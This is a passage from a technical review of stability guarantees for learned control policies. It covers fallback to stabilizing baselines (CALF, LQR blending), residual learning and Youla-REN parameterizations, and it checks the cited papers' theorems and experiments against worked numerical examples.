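For the plant x′ = 2x + u with cost x² + u² and γ = 0.99, C is 4.23 and the limit is 100, so a policy can cost up to about 95x² more than the optimum and still be provably stable. This margin falls to 5.8x² at γ = 0.9 and disappears at γ = 0.75, although the optimal policy is stable for every γ above 1/3.

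This condition can be used to show that an improved policy is stable even with discounting. If the baseline's discounted cost is below Q(x)/(1 − γ) at every state, any policy that costs no more than the baseline from every starting state is also stable. An improvement in average return would not be enough. At γ = 0.99, the halving policy's cost is 4.32x², which is below the limit of 100x².

Westenbroek and colleagues widen the margin by adding the change W(x′) − W(x) to each step's cost. If at every state some action lowers W by at least the original step cost, C is at most zero and the optimal policy is stable for every discount factor. A baseline's undiscounted cost-to-go on the true system meets this condition, because the baseline's own actions lower it by the step cost. If W is that cost-to-go and γ = 0, the optimal policy is the one that one round of policy iteration would produce from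 the baseline.

Experiments on two real machines used γ = 0. A four-legged robot started with a model-based controller that tracked the commanded speed poorly, and W came from a simplified linear model. After five minutes of data, the learned policy tracked the speed much better. In a simulated comparison, the method took about 2,000 steps to reach a tracking error that took about 24,000 steps with a standard cost. For a cart-pole, W was the value function of a policy that was trained in simulation and did not work well on the real machine. With data from one ten-second run, the corrected policy could swing up the pole, and after a second run it also recovered from several pushes.

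The experiments do not test the theorem's conditions. The benefit also depends on W being a reasonable guess for the real system, so the designer needs a model that captures that system's main features.

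## Controllers that fall back on a stabilizing baseline

Training on recorded transitions rarely comes with a proof that the learned policy is stable. An operator with a stabilizing baseline can instead let the learned policy act part of the time and prove that the combination is stable. The chiller plants similarly returned control to their old rules, but without a proof. A proof is necessary because switching between two controllers can destabilize a system even if each one stabilizes it alone.

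### Switching and averaging

Take two copies of the plant x′ = 2x + u, with states x₁ and x₂ and a separate action for each. Controller A applies the halving policy to both and adds 4x₂ to the first action. Controller B applies the halving policy to both and adds 4x₁ to the second action. The closed loops are

- under A: x₁′ = 0.5x₁ + 4x₂ and x₂′ = 0.5x₂;
- under B: x₁′ = 0.5x₁ and x₂′ = 0.5x₂ + 4x₁.

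A and B are both stable. Under A, for example, x₂ halves at every step, so its effect on x₁ dies out. But if the operator applies the average of the two actions, a state that starts at x₁ = x₂ = 1 grows by a factor of 2.5 per step. A weighted average is unstable whenever A gets between about 1.6 and 98.4 per cent of the weight. Alternating between A and B eventually multiplies the state by about 16.5 every two steps.

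Li, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Equipping Black-Box Policies with Model-Based Advice for Stable Nonlinear Control*, prove a general version for linear systems with at least two states and as many independent inputs as states. For almost any linear controller and any weight strictly between 0 and 1, there is a second, stabilizing controller that makes the weighted average unstable. Their theorem excludes only a first controller that brings every state to zero in one step. It should also exclude controllers that shrink every state by the same factor, such as the halving policy on both plants, because averaging one of these with any stabilizing linear controller gives another stabilizing controller.

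### Critic as Lyapunov Function

Osinenko, Yaremenko and colleagues (2024), in *Critic as Lyapunov function (CALF)*, avoid endless switching by limiting how often the learned policy can act. Their algorithm, CALF, trains a critic, a function that estimates the remaining cost from a state and action. It also stores the critic's value Q† from the last successful update. Each step then works as follows:

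1. The algorithm reads the state x and finds the action with the lowest cost according to the stored critic.
2. It tries to refit the critic to recent data under two constraints. The new value must be at least ν̄ below Q†, and it must lie between C_low‖x‖² and C_up‖x‖², where the designer chooses ν̄ and both coefficients.
3. If a critic meets both constraints, the algorithm stores it and uses the learned action. Otherwise it keeps the old critic and uses the baseline's action.

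The convergence proof relies on counting successful updates. Each one lowers Q† by at least ν̄, and Q† is never negative, so at most about Q₀/ν̄ updates can succeed from an initial value of Q₀. With Q₀ = 10 and ν̄ = 0.1, this allows 100 learned actions. After the last of them, the baseline acts alone. By assumption it converges from every state, so the combined controller converges too. The time to get close to the target is at most the number of successful updates times the longest time the baseline needs from any state where it takes over.

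Limiting the number of switches would not by itself prevent enormous excursions. In the example with controllers A and B, 100 rounds of alternation could multiply the state by more than 10¹²⁰ before the switching stopped. The lower limit on the critic prevents this, because an update can succeed only where C_low‖x‖² is below Q†. Starts very close to the target are also safe, because if C_up‖x‖² is initially at most ν̄, no update can succeed away from the target and the baseline acts alone throughout.

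The critic does not have to show that the learned policy is stable. Its value can fall because the weights changed, even if the state moved away from the target. Yaremenko, Dobriborsci and colleagues (2024), in *A novel agent with formal goal-reaching guarantees*, note that with a small enough ν̄ and a reasonable critic, the learner can carry out any finite sequence of actions without interruption. A rule that simply allowed 100 learned actions per run would give the same convergence result.

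### What an operator gets from the theorem

CALF needs no dynamics model, but the operator must already know that the baseline stabilizes the true system from every state. No baseline can do this for the plant x′ = 2x + u if actions are limited to between −1 and 1, and a single learned action could push the state beyond recovery. Osinenko and colleagues refer to one of their earlier papers for baselines that work only in a limited region.

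Because the number of learned actions is limited, the method suits tasks that restart often, such as driving a robot to a target, better than a plant that runs for months. At ten actions per second, 100 learned actions last ten seconds, and the baseline then controls the machine for the rest of the run.

The theorem does not guarantee a lower cost than the baseline's. Suppose the plant x′ = 2x + u allows actions of size up to 3|x|, with Q₀ = 10, C_low = 0.01 and a loose upper limit. A badly trained critic could then allow learned actions at states up to about 31, and one more such action could take the state to about 155. The halving policy would bring the state back toward zero, but at a cost of about 104,000, compared with 4.33 when starting from x = 1. Raising C_low to 1 would restrict learned actions to states up to about 3, but would also leave the learner less freedom to improve on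 the baseline.

### The mobile-robot experiments

Osinenko and colleagues tested CALF on a simulated two-wheeled robot that had to drive about 1.4 metres to a target within 30 seconds. Near the direct route was a small area where the robot was penalized and could move at only 1 centimetre per second. At the centre of this area, the penalty was about 159 per step, compared with 0.61 for the distance from the target. The baseline controller ignored the area, so a learner could easily do better by going round it.

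Over 25 random seeds, CALF always reached the target and had a lower cost than the baseline. In its best episodes, it always avoided the high-cost area. A variant without the baseline or enforced constraints avoided that area only in some of its best episodes, and the ordinary version of that algorithm never reached the target. Model predictive control with a 15-step horizon had the lowest cost, but it needs a dynamics model. Every episode began from the same position. Osinenko and colleagues plot the costs but don't give a percentage improvement over the baseline.

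The method in the group's earlier paper, *A reinforcement learning method with closed-loop stability guarantee*, needs both a dynamics model and a known control Lyapunov function. In a simulated system with three state variables, the learned controller's cost was 20 to 40 per cent lower than the baseline's from most of the starting states tested. The cost function penalized actions heavily, and the learned controller used less control effort by converging more slowly.

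Yaremenko and colleagues also tried CALF on a real TurtleBot3 robot. They report that it reached a lower total cost than PPO and the modified algorithm after few training episodes, and that it considerably outperformed the baseline. However, the robot runs reproduced each algorithm's best result, so they are weak evidence of performance in a typical episode.

### Later versions

The same paper extends the theorem to systems with random dynamics. If the baseline reaches the target with probability at least 1 − η from every state, then so does CALF. For a fixed baseline, the allowance η makes no difference, because a fixed baseline that meets this condition must succeed with probability 1. If it could get permanently stuck in some state, its chance of success from that state would be zero, which the condition rules out.

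The theorem does not cover a baseline known only to succeed 99 per cent of the time from ordinary states. The risk can accumulate because each learned action may require a new recovery. If each of 100 recoveries has a 1 per cent chance of permanent failure, the total risk is about 63 per cent.

*An agent design with goal reaching guarantees for enhancement of learning* (Osinenko, Yaremenko and colleagues, 2024) adapts the approach to almost any learning algorithm that has a critic. *Multi-CALF* (2025) combines a policy trained for high reward with one known to reach the target, and the combination has the same guarantee of reaching it as the second policy.

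The newest version removes the baseline by the end of training. *An Agency-Transferring Model-Free Policy Enhancement Technique* (Bolychev, Malaniya and colleagues, 2026) uses the learned action if its estimated return exceeds the best estimate so far in the episode by a set margin. Otherwise it uses the learned action with probability pλᵏ, where k is the number of steps since the episode began. With p = 0.9 and λ = 0.9955, this random rule selects about 200 learned actions on average, even in an episode that never ends. The critic has an upper limit, so the margin rule can apply only finitely often. In such an episode, the baseline therefore eventually acts alone, as in CALF.

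During training, p and λ rise to 1, after which the learned network acts without the baseline. Bolychev and colleagues say that their main theorem explains the high success rates during training but does not guarantee them, because it assumes episodes of unlimited length. They derive a separate lower bound on the final network's success probability under further assumptions. In simulated control tasks, their method reached the target more often than the comparison methods, both during training and after the baseline was removed. Its returns matched or exceeded those of the competitive methods.

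### Gradually reducing the weight of a learned policy

Li and colleagues combine a finished policy, which they treat as a black box, with an LQR controller. They assume that the system is x′ = Ax + Bu + f(x, u), where the designer knows A and B but not the remainder f, which may change over time. The combined action is

u = λπ̂(x) + (1 − λ)(−Kx),

where π̂ is the black-box policy and −Kx is the LQR action for the known linear part. The weight λ starts at 1 and falls by at least α at every step until it reaches zero, unless the state hits the target exactly.

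The weight λ can also fall faster. At each step, the algorithm compares the black-box policy's past departures from the LQR action with the corrections that the observed model errors would have required. If the two agree poorly, λ drops. The stability theorem holds for any choice of these drops, because λ reaches zero within about 1/α steps and the LQR controller then acts alone.

The theorem requires f to be small enough for the LQR controller to stabilize the true system. If the linear closed loop shrinks the norm of every state to at most ρ times its previous value at each step, the Lipschitz constant of f must be below (1 − ρ)/(1 + ‖K‖). For x′ = 2x + u and the optimal gain of 1.618, this limit is 0.236.

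A poor black-box policy can make the state grow very large before λ reaches zero. If π̂ applies no control on this plant and λ falls only at the minimum rate, the state grows by a factor of about 15 with α = 0.1, and about 3 × 10¹⁰ with α = 0.01, before it starts to shrink. A larger α limits this growth but gives a good policy less time to act.

### The bound on cost relative to the optimum

Li and colleagues also bound the ratio of the combined policy's cost to that of an optimal controller that knows f in advance. The bound applies only if f is small and the black-box action is within ε‖x‖ of the optimal action at every state. On the plant x′ = 2x + u, ε must be below about 0.095 even if the linear model is exact, so a linear policy needs a gain between about 1.52 and 1.71. The bound therefore does not apply to the halving policy, which has a gain of 1.5, although its cost is only 2.3 per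 cent above the optimum.

The first term of the bound is (1 − λ) times a constant, where λ is now the final weight. The final weight is zero unless the state reaches the target exactly while the weight is still positive, which does not happen under ordinary convergence. On this plant the constant is about 188, so the bound allows a cost of more than 188 times the optimum. The bound therefore cannot show that the combined policy is better than the baseline, which is optimal when f is zero.

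### Cart-pole and car-charging tests

On a simulated cart-pole, Li and colleagues combined four pre-trained policies with an LQR controller designed for twice the true masses. Two of the policies, one of them trained with PPO, became unstable when the pole started at a large angle, but the adaptive combination stabilized the pole.

Their second test simulated five electric-car chargers, using data from a real garage. They trained the black-box policy with soft actor-critic on charging sessions from before the COVID-19 pandemic, and drivers' arrival times later changed. The table gives average total rewards.

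| Test period | Black-box policy | Adaptive combination | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the pandemic | 1,602 | 1,489 | −7% |
| Early pandemic | 766 | 840 | +10% |
| May to August 2021 | 1,540 | 1,951 | +27% |

The combination lost some reward while the training data were representative and gained more after conditions changed. But Li and colleagues do not report the LQR controller's reward on its own, so we can't tell whether adding the learned policy improved on that baseline. The charging system also violates one of the theorem's assumptions, because new cars can arrive when the state is at its target.

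### When the baseline stabilizes only the nominal model

CALF's theorem guarantees nothing if the baseline stabilizes the nominal model but not the true system. In the earlier example with uncertain motor strength b, the halving policy stabilizes the nominal plant, but at b = 0.65 the state grows by 2.5 per cent per step. Suppose CALF's learned actions follow the policy u = −1.618x, which stabilizes this plant. CALF takes at most 100 of these actions, which shrink the state to no less than about 0.5 per cent of its starting size. The baseline then takes over permanently and destabilizes the plant, so the state returns to its starting size within about 215 steps and keeps growing.

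The method of Li and colleagues tolerates some model error. With an LQR gain of 1.618, their theorem covers values of b between about 0.76 and 1.24. For the same controller, the stability test from Dean and colleagues covers a wider range, from 0.618 to 1.382.

An operator can apply such a test to the baseline before using either method. If the baseline stabilizes every linear model in the uncertainty set, CALF converges on all of them, because its proof uses no other property of the dynamics. The same argument applies to the adaptive combination once λ reaches zero, provided the state has stayed finite and within the region where the linear models hold.

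## Controllers that are stable by construction

Restricting the learner to policies that stabilize the system lets the learned policy act all the time, whereas fallback rules protect the machine by limiting how long the policy can act. The closed loop then stays stable throughout training, even if the reward does not favour stability or the optimizer stops early. Perkins and Barto did this with a few hand-designed controllers, and newer methods search over neural networks.

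### Adding an unrestricted network to the baseline

Residual learning, a popular way to combine a network with an existing controller, has no such guarantee. It adds a network's correction to the baseline's action and trains only the network. Silver, Allen and colleagues (2018), in *Residual Policy Learning*, tested this on six simulated robot tasks with imperfect baselines. The corrections consistently improved on the baselines, including on long tasks with rare rewards where reinforcement learning alone failed. *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control* (2018) adds a learned policy to a hand-engineered controller, and *Residual MPC* (2025) adds one to model predictive control for walking robots.

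If the correction is zero, the policy is the baseline, so training can start from behaviour that already works. *Grasp and Motion Planning for Dexterous Manipulation for the Real Robot Challenge* (2021) describes a learner that kept the correction at zero for the first million steps while it estimated the baseline's value. The network then began with small corrections.

The corrections can grow as training continues because nothing limits their size. For example, if the plant is x′ = 1.2x + u + w, where w is an unknown disturbance, and the baseline is u = −0.7x, the state halves at every step when w = 0. Adding a learned correction rx to u changes the factor from 0.5 to 0.5 + r, so the loop is stable only for r between −1.5 and 0.5. A single training update can move r outside this range.

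### Feeding the network prediction errors

Control engineers have known since the 1970s how to describe every stabilizing linear controller of a linear system. The Youla parameterization, named after one of its inventors, starts from a single stabilizing controller. It then expresses all the others in terms of a stable system Q that the designer can choose freely. Barbara, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *React to Surprises*, develop a version for nonlinear systems in which Q is a neural network. Their controller has three parts:

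- The baseline controller stabilizes the system on its own.
- An observer runs a model alongside the machine and predicts each measurement.
- The network Q receives the prediction error, which is the measurement minus the prediction, and its output is added to the baseline's action.

On the example plant, the prediction error at step t is

eₜ = xₜ − (1.2xₜ₋₁ + uₜ₋₁),

which equals the last disturbance, wₜ₋₁, if the model is exact. The simplest Q multiplies this error by a fixed gain q. The closed loop is then

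xₜ₊₁ = 0.5xₜ + wₜ + qwₜ₋₁.

The gain q changes how the system responds to disturbances but does not change the factor 0.5, so the loop is stable for every q. A residual correction responds to the state, which it also changes, whereas Q responds to a signal that its output cannot affect.

This restriction does not exclude any good linear controllers. For example, to reproduce the policy u = −kx, Q can keep a memory sₜ = (1.2 − k)sₜ₋₁ + eₜ and add (0.7 − k)sₜ to the baseline's action. The memory is stable exactly when 1.2 − k lies between −1 and 1, which is also the condition for u = −kx to stabilize the plant.

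The learner still has to keep Q stable during training. For a single memory, it could write the factor as tanh(θ), which lies between −1 and 1 for every real number θ. Barbara and colleagues use a recurrent equilibrium network (REN), which extends this idea to a whole network with memory. Any list of real-valued parameters gives a stable REN, so ordinary gradient descent needs no extra constraints. *Youla-REN* (Wang and Manchester, 2021) introduced the idea of using a REN as Q. However, running a REN requires solving an equation at every time step, which can be slow for large networks, and RENs do not easily accommodate sparse structures such as those of image networks.

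### What the theorems cover

The theorems use a form of stability called contraction. A closed loop is contracting if any two trajectories with the same inputs and disturbances approach each other exponentially, wherever they start. If the target is an equilibrium of the undisturbed loop, every undisturbed trajectory converges to it. The theorems also require the loop to be Lipschitz, which means roughly that a small change in the inputs causes a proportionally small change in the response.

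*Learning over All Stabilizing Nonlinear Controllers for a Partially-Observed Linear System* (2021) proves the main theorem for linear systems. The theorem assumes that the linear model is exact and that the baseline and the observer are stable. Every contracting, Lipschitz Q then gives a contracting, Lipschitz closed loop. Conversely, every controller, linear or nonlinear, that gives such a closed loop can be written in this form. The controller need not measure the whole state. Because the observer's model is linear and exact, the control action affects the real state and the observer's estimate equally, so it cancels out of the prediction error.

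Barbara and colleagues prove a similar theorem for nonlinear systems when the controller measures the whole state. The baseline loop must be contracting and Lipschitz, and the model must again be exact. The prediction error then equals the last disturbance, as in the example.

If the system is nonlinear and the observer has to estimate part of the state, the action may no longer cancel. Their counterexample, with the reference signal set to zero, is the stable plant

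x′ = 0.5|x| + u + w.

The baseline does nothing. The observer uses the same equation without w and does not correct its estimate from measurements. The learned part adds the action min(2.5 − 5e, 0), which is contracting and Lipschitz. We calculated that, under a constant disturbance of 2, the state settles at about −1.4 if the state starts at 0 and the estimate at −1. If the state starts at −1 and the estimate at 0, the state cycles forever through about 6.3, −0.9 and −9.3, so the loop is not contracting. In this example the controller could measure x, so an observer that predicted from the latest measurement would avoid the problem. That is not possible when part of the state is hidden.

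A weaker property, which Barbara and colleagues call d-tube contraction, still holds. The distance between two trajectories with the same inputs is at most a term that decays exponentially plus a constant times the largest disturbance so far, so without disturbances the trajectories converge to each other. In the counterexample, the prediction error eventually stays within 4 whatever the action, because at each step its size at least halves before the disturbance adds at most 2. The learned action is therefore at most 17.5 in size, and the state eventually stays within 31.

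### When the model is wrong

All of these results assume that the observer's model is exact. Suppose the designer uses 1.2 in the model, but the true coefficient a in x′ = ax + u + w is 1.3. The prediction error is then 0.1xₜ₋₁ + wₜ₋₁, which depends on the state, and the learned part closes a new feedback loop:

xₜ₊₁ = 0.6xₜ + 0.1qxₜ₋₁ + wₜ + qwₜ₋₁.

This loop is stable only if q lies between −10 and 4. The table shows how the range depends on the error in a and compares it with the range for a residual correction rx.

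| True a | Baseline: state multiplied by | Stable values of q | Stable values of r |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | all | −1.5 to 0.5 |
| 1.21 | 0.51 | −100 to 49 | −1.51 to 0.49 |
| 1.3 | 0.6 | −10 to 4 | −1.6 to 0.4 |
| 1.5 | 0.8 | −3.3 to 0.67 | −1.8 to 0.2 |

For uncertain models, Barbara and colleagues add a condition based on the small-gain theorem. Let μ be the largest amplification from the added action to the prediction error, and let γ be the largest amplification by Q. The loop is stable if μγ < 1. At a = 1.3, a constant added action of 1 eventually shifts the state by 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5, and a tenth of this shift appears in the prediction error, so μ = 0.25. The condition becomes 0.25|q| < 1, or |q| < 4. This gives the correct upper limit but excludes the gains between −10 and −4, which are also stable. However, the condition covers every Q with an amplification below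 4, including nonlinear networks with memory.

The same test limits a residual correction to a gain below 0.4, because the residual network receives the full shift of 2.5. A network that receives prediction errors sees only a tenth of that shift, so its gain limit is ten times as high at this level of model error.

The small-gain test covers only errors that the uncertainty set includes. Suppose a = 1.2 is exactly right, but the motor responds one step late. The baseline still stabilizes the plant, but the stable range of q shrinks to about −0.35 to 0.66. Without the delay, q = −0.5 would minimize the average squared state, reducing it by 25 per cent. With the delay, this choice makes the state oscillate with an amplitude that grows by about 10 per cent per step.

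A famous example from adaptive control, in which a controller adjusts its own gains while it runs, shows that a stability proof can fail on unmodelled dynamics. The proofs of the late 1970s assumed that the designer knew the plant's relative degree, which roughly measures how indirectly the input affects the output. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, simulated such a controller on a plant whose main response decayed over about one second. The plant also had a pair of well-damped responses, missing from the design model, that decayed about 15 times faster. With a constant reference signal and a small sinusoidal disturbance, the output seemed to settle, but one of the gains kept drifting until the system became unstable. In a commentary printed with the paper, Karl Johan Åström attributed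 the drift to the constant reference signal, which carries only enough information to determine one of the two gains. Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013), in *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, proved that keeping the adapted gain within fixed limits keeps the state bounded for a class of unmodelled dynamics that includes this example.

### Three simulated tests

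Barbara and colleagues tested their policies, called Youla-RENs, in three simulations. They trained the policies by differentiating through the simulator's equations, so the method needed a model for training as well as for the observer. They plotted the costs but gave no percentage improvements.

The first system has three state variables, and the controller takes noisy measurements of two. The cost is the size of the action plus 500 times any excess over a soft limit, so it does not reward stability, and doing nothing has the lowest cost. By our calculation, small deviations in the uncontrolled system die out on their own, but the system has an unstable rest point at x₁ = x₃ = 1, and states pushed well past it can diverge. Barbara and colleagues describe the uncontrolled system as unstable. Over ten random seeds, the Youla-REN achieved a much lower cost than the baseline and kept the loop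 stable. Its action exceeded the soft limit only briefly.

The second test is a linear quadratic Gaussian (LQG) problem, which adds noise and incomplete measurements to LQR. The controller measures one of the two state variables. The optimal controller is very close to instability, so good and unstable policies can have almost the same parameters. The baseline was an LQG controller designed for much weaker disturbances than those in the test. Each training run covered only 100 seconds.

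For comparison, Barbara and colleagues trained the same kind of network as a residual correction, without guaranteeing closed-loop stability. Over ten random seeds, the Youla-RENs converged smoothly to a near-optimal cost, while the residual policies never came close to that cost and sometimes became unstable during training. After 1,500 and 4,000 rounds of training, residual policies had a lower cost than the baseline over the training horizon but diverged in longer tests, so a 100-second test would not have revealed the instability.

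**An uncertain pole mass.** The third system is a linearized cart-pole with a 10-metre pole, whose mass could be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.35 kg. The baseline was an LQG controller designed for 0.2 kg, with an observer tuned to keep the loop stable over the whole range. Each training batch contained 64 random masses. The small-gain test set the Youla-REN's amplification limit, and the Youla-REN was compared with an unconstrained residual long short-term memory (LSTM) network.

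The Youla-REN remained stable for every mass in tests eight times as long as the training runs. Its cost was close to that of a fixed LQG controller designed for the true mass. The LSTM did well for most masses but diverged for light poles, and the divergence became visible only after the training horizon. LSTMs trained without a baseline did not reliably find stabilizing policies. Some reached a cost similar to the Youla-REN's after many more rounds of training, but even the best one diverged in longer tests.

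Barbara and colleagues also trained a residual REN with an amplification limit that guaranteed stability, but it performed far worse than the Youla-REN. Both networks had input filters that allowed more gain at some frequencies than at others. With these filters included, the small-gain test allowed the Youla-REN about 230 times as much gain as the residual REN. A linear Q and a version without the filter were also stable but performed worse than the full design.

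The guarantee therefore depends on how accurately the designer can bound μ. This was straightforward for the cart-pole because the system was linear and had only one unknown parameter. Barbara and colleagues leave estimating tight bounds for complex systems such as robots to future work.

### Choosing among certified gains

In *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes*, Tsai, Zahed and colleagues (2026) use a simpler policy class. Their learner controls a simulated quadcopter by choosing from a finite table of feedback gains, each of which stabilizes the model. The aim is forward invariance, meaning that a state that starts in a given safe set never leaves it. They compared the learned rule with versions that sometimes or always chose gains at random, using 40 ten-second runs for each.

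| How the gains were chosen | Average total reward | Average number of switches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learned rule | −1,873 | 27 |
| Learned rule, 10% random choices | −1,914 | 206 |
| Learned rule, 30% random choices | −2,143 | 515 |
| Random choices only | −2,353 | 987 |

No run ended in an unsafe state, and the largest pitch angle was about 19 degrees. But after 40 runs without a failure, each rule's true failure rate could still be as high as 7 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

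We don't think the theorem proves that switching is safe. It gives each set of gains its own Lyapunov function, and a state can stay in one controller's safe set while leaving another's. The earlier controllers A and B were each stable, but alternating between them made the state diverge. A proof for arbitrary switching would need a single safe set that every controller preserves, such as one defined by a shared Lyapunov function, as in Perkins and Barto. Tsai and colleagues also describe a minimum time between switches, which can help, but the random rule seems to have switched at almost every one of the 1,000 steps in a ten-second run.

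The comparison also omits a controller with fixed gains, so it shows only that the learned choices were better than random ones, not that switching improves on an ordinary baseline.

### Stable policies that cost more than the baseline

Even when a policy class contains the baseline, training may return a worse policy. On the example plant, with an exact model and random disturbances of variance 1, the baseline has an average squared state of 1.33. With q = 10, the loop is still stable but the average squared state is 148.

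Model error can raise the true cost even if training finds the optimum on the model. Suppose the cost is the average squared action, as in a task where only energy use matters. If the learner can choose only q, the best q for the modelled plant is about 0.226. The table shows the cost of using this q on three possible plants. The loop is stable on all three.

| True a | Baseline's cost | Cost with q = 0.226 |
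| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.2 (the model) | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| 1.3 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| 1.5 | 1.36 | 1.98 |

The learned part lowers the cost by 13 per cent on the model but raises it by 45 per cent at a = 1.5. An operator could instead choose Q by its worst-case improvement over the baseline, as Petrik and colleagues do for finite MDPs, and keep Q at zero if no other choice is certain to improve on it. If a could be anywhere between 1.2 and 1.5, Q would have to stay at zero, because the baseline has the lowest cost of any stabilizing policy at a ≈ 1.41.
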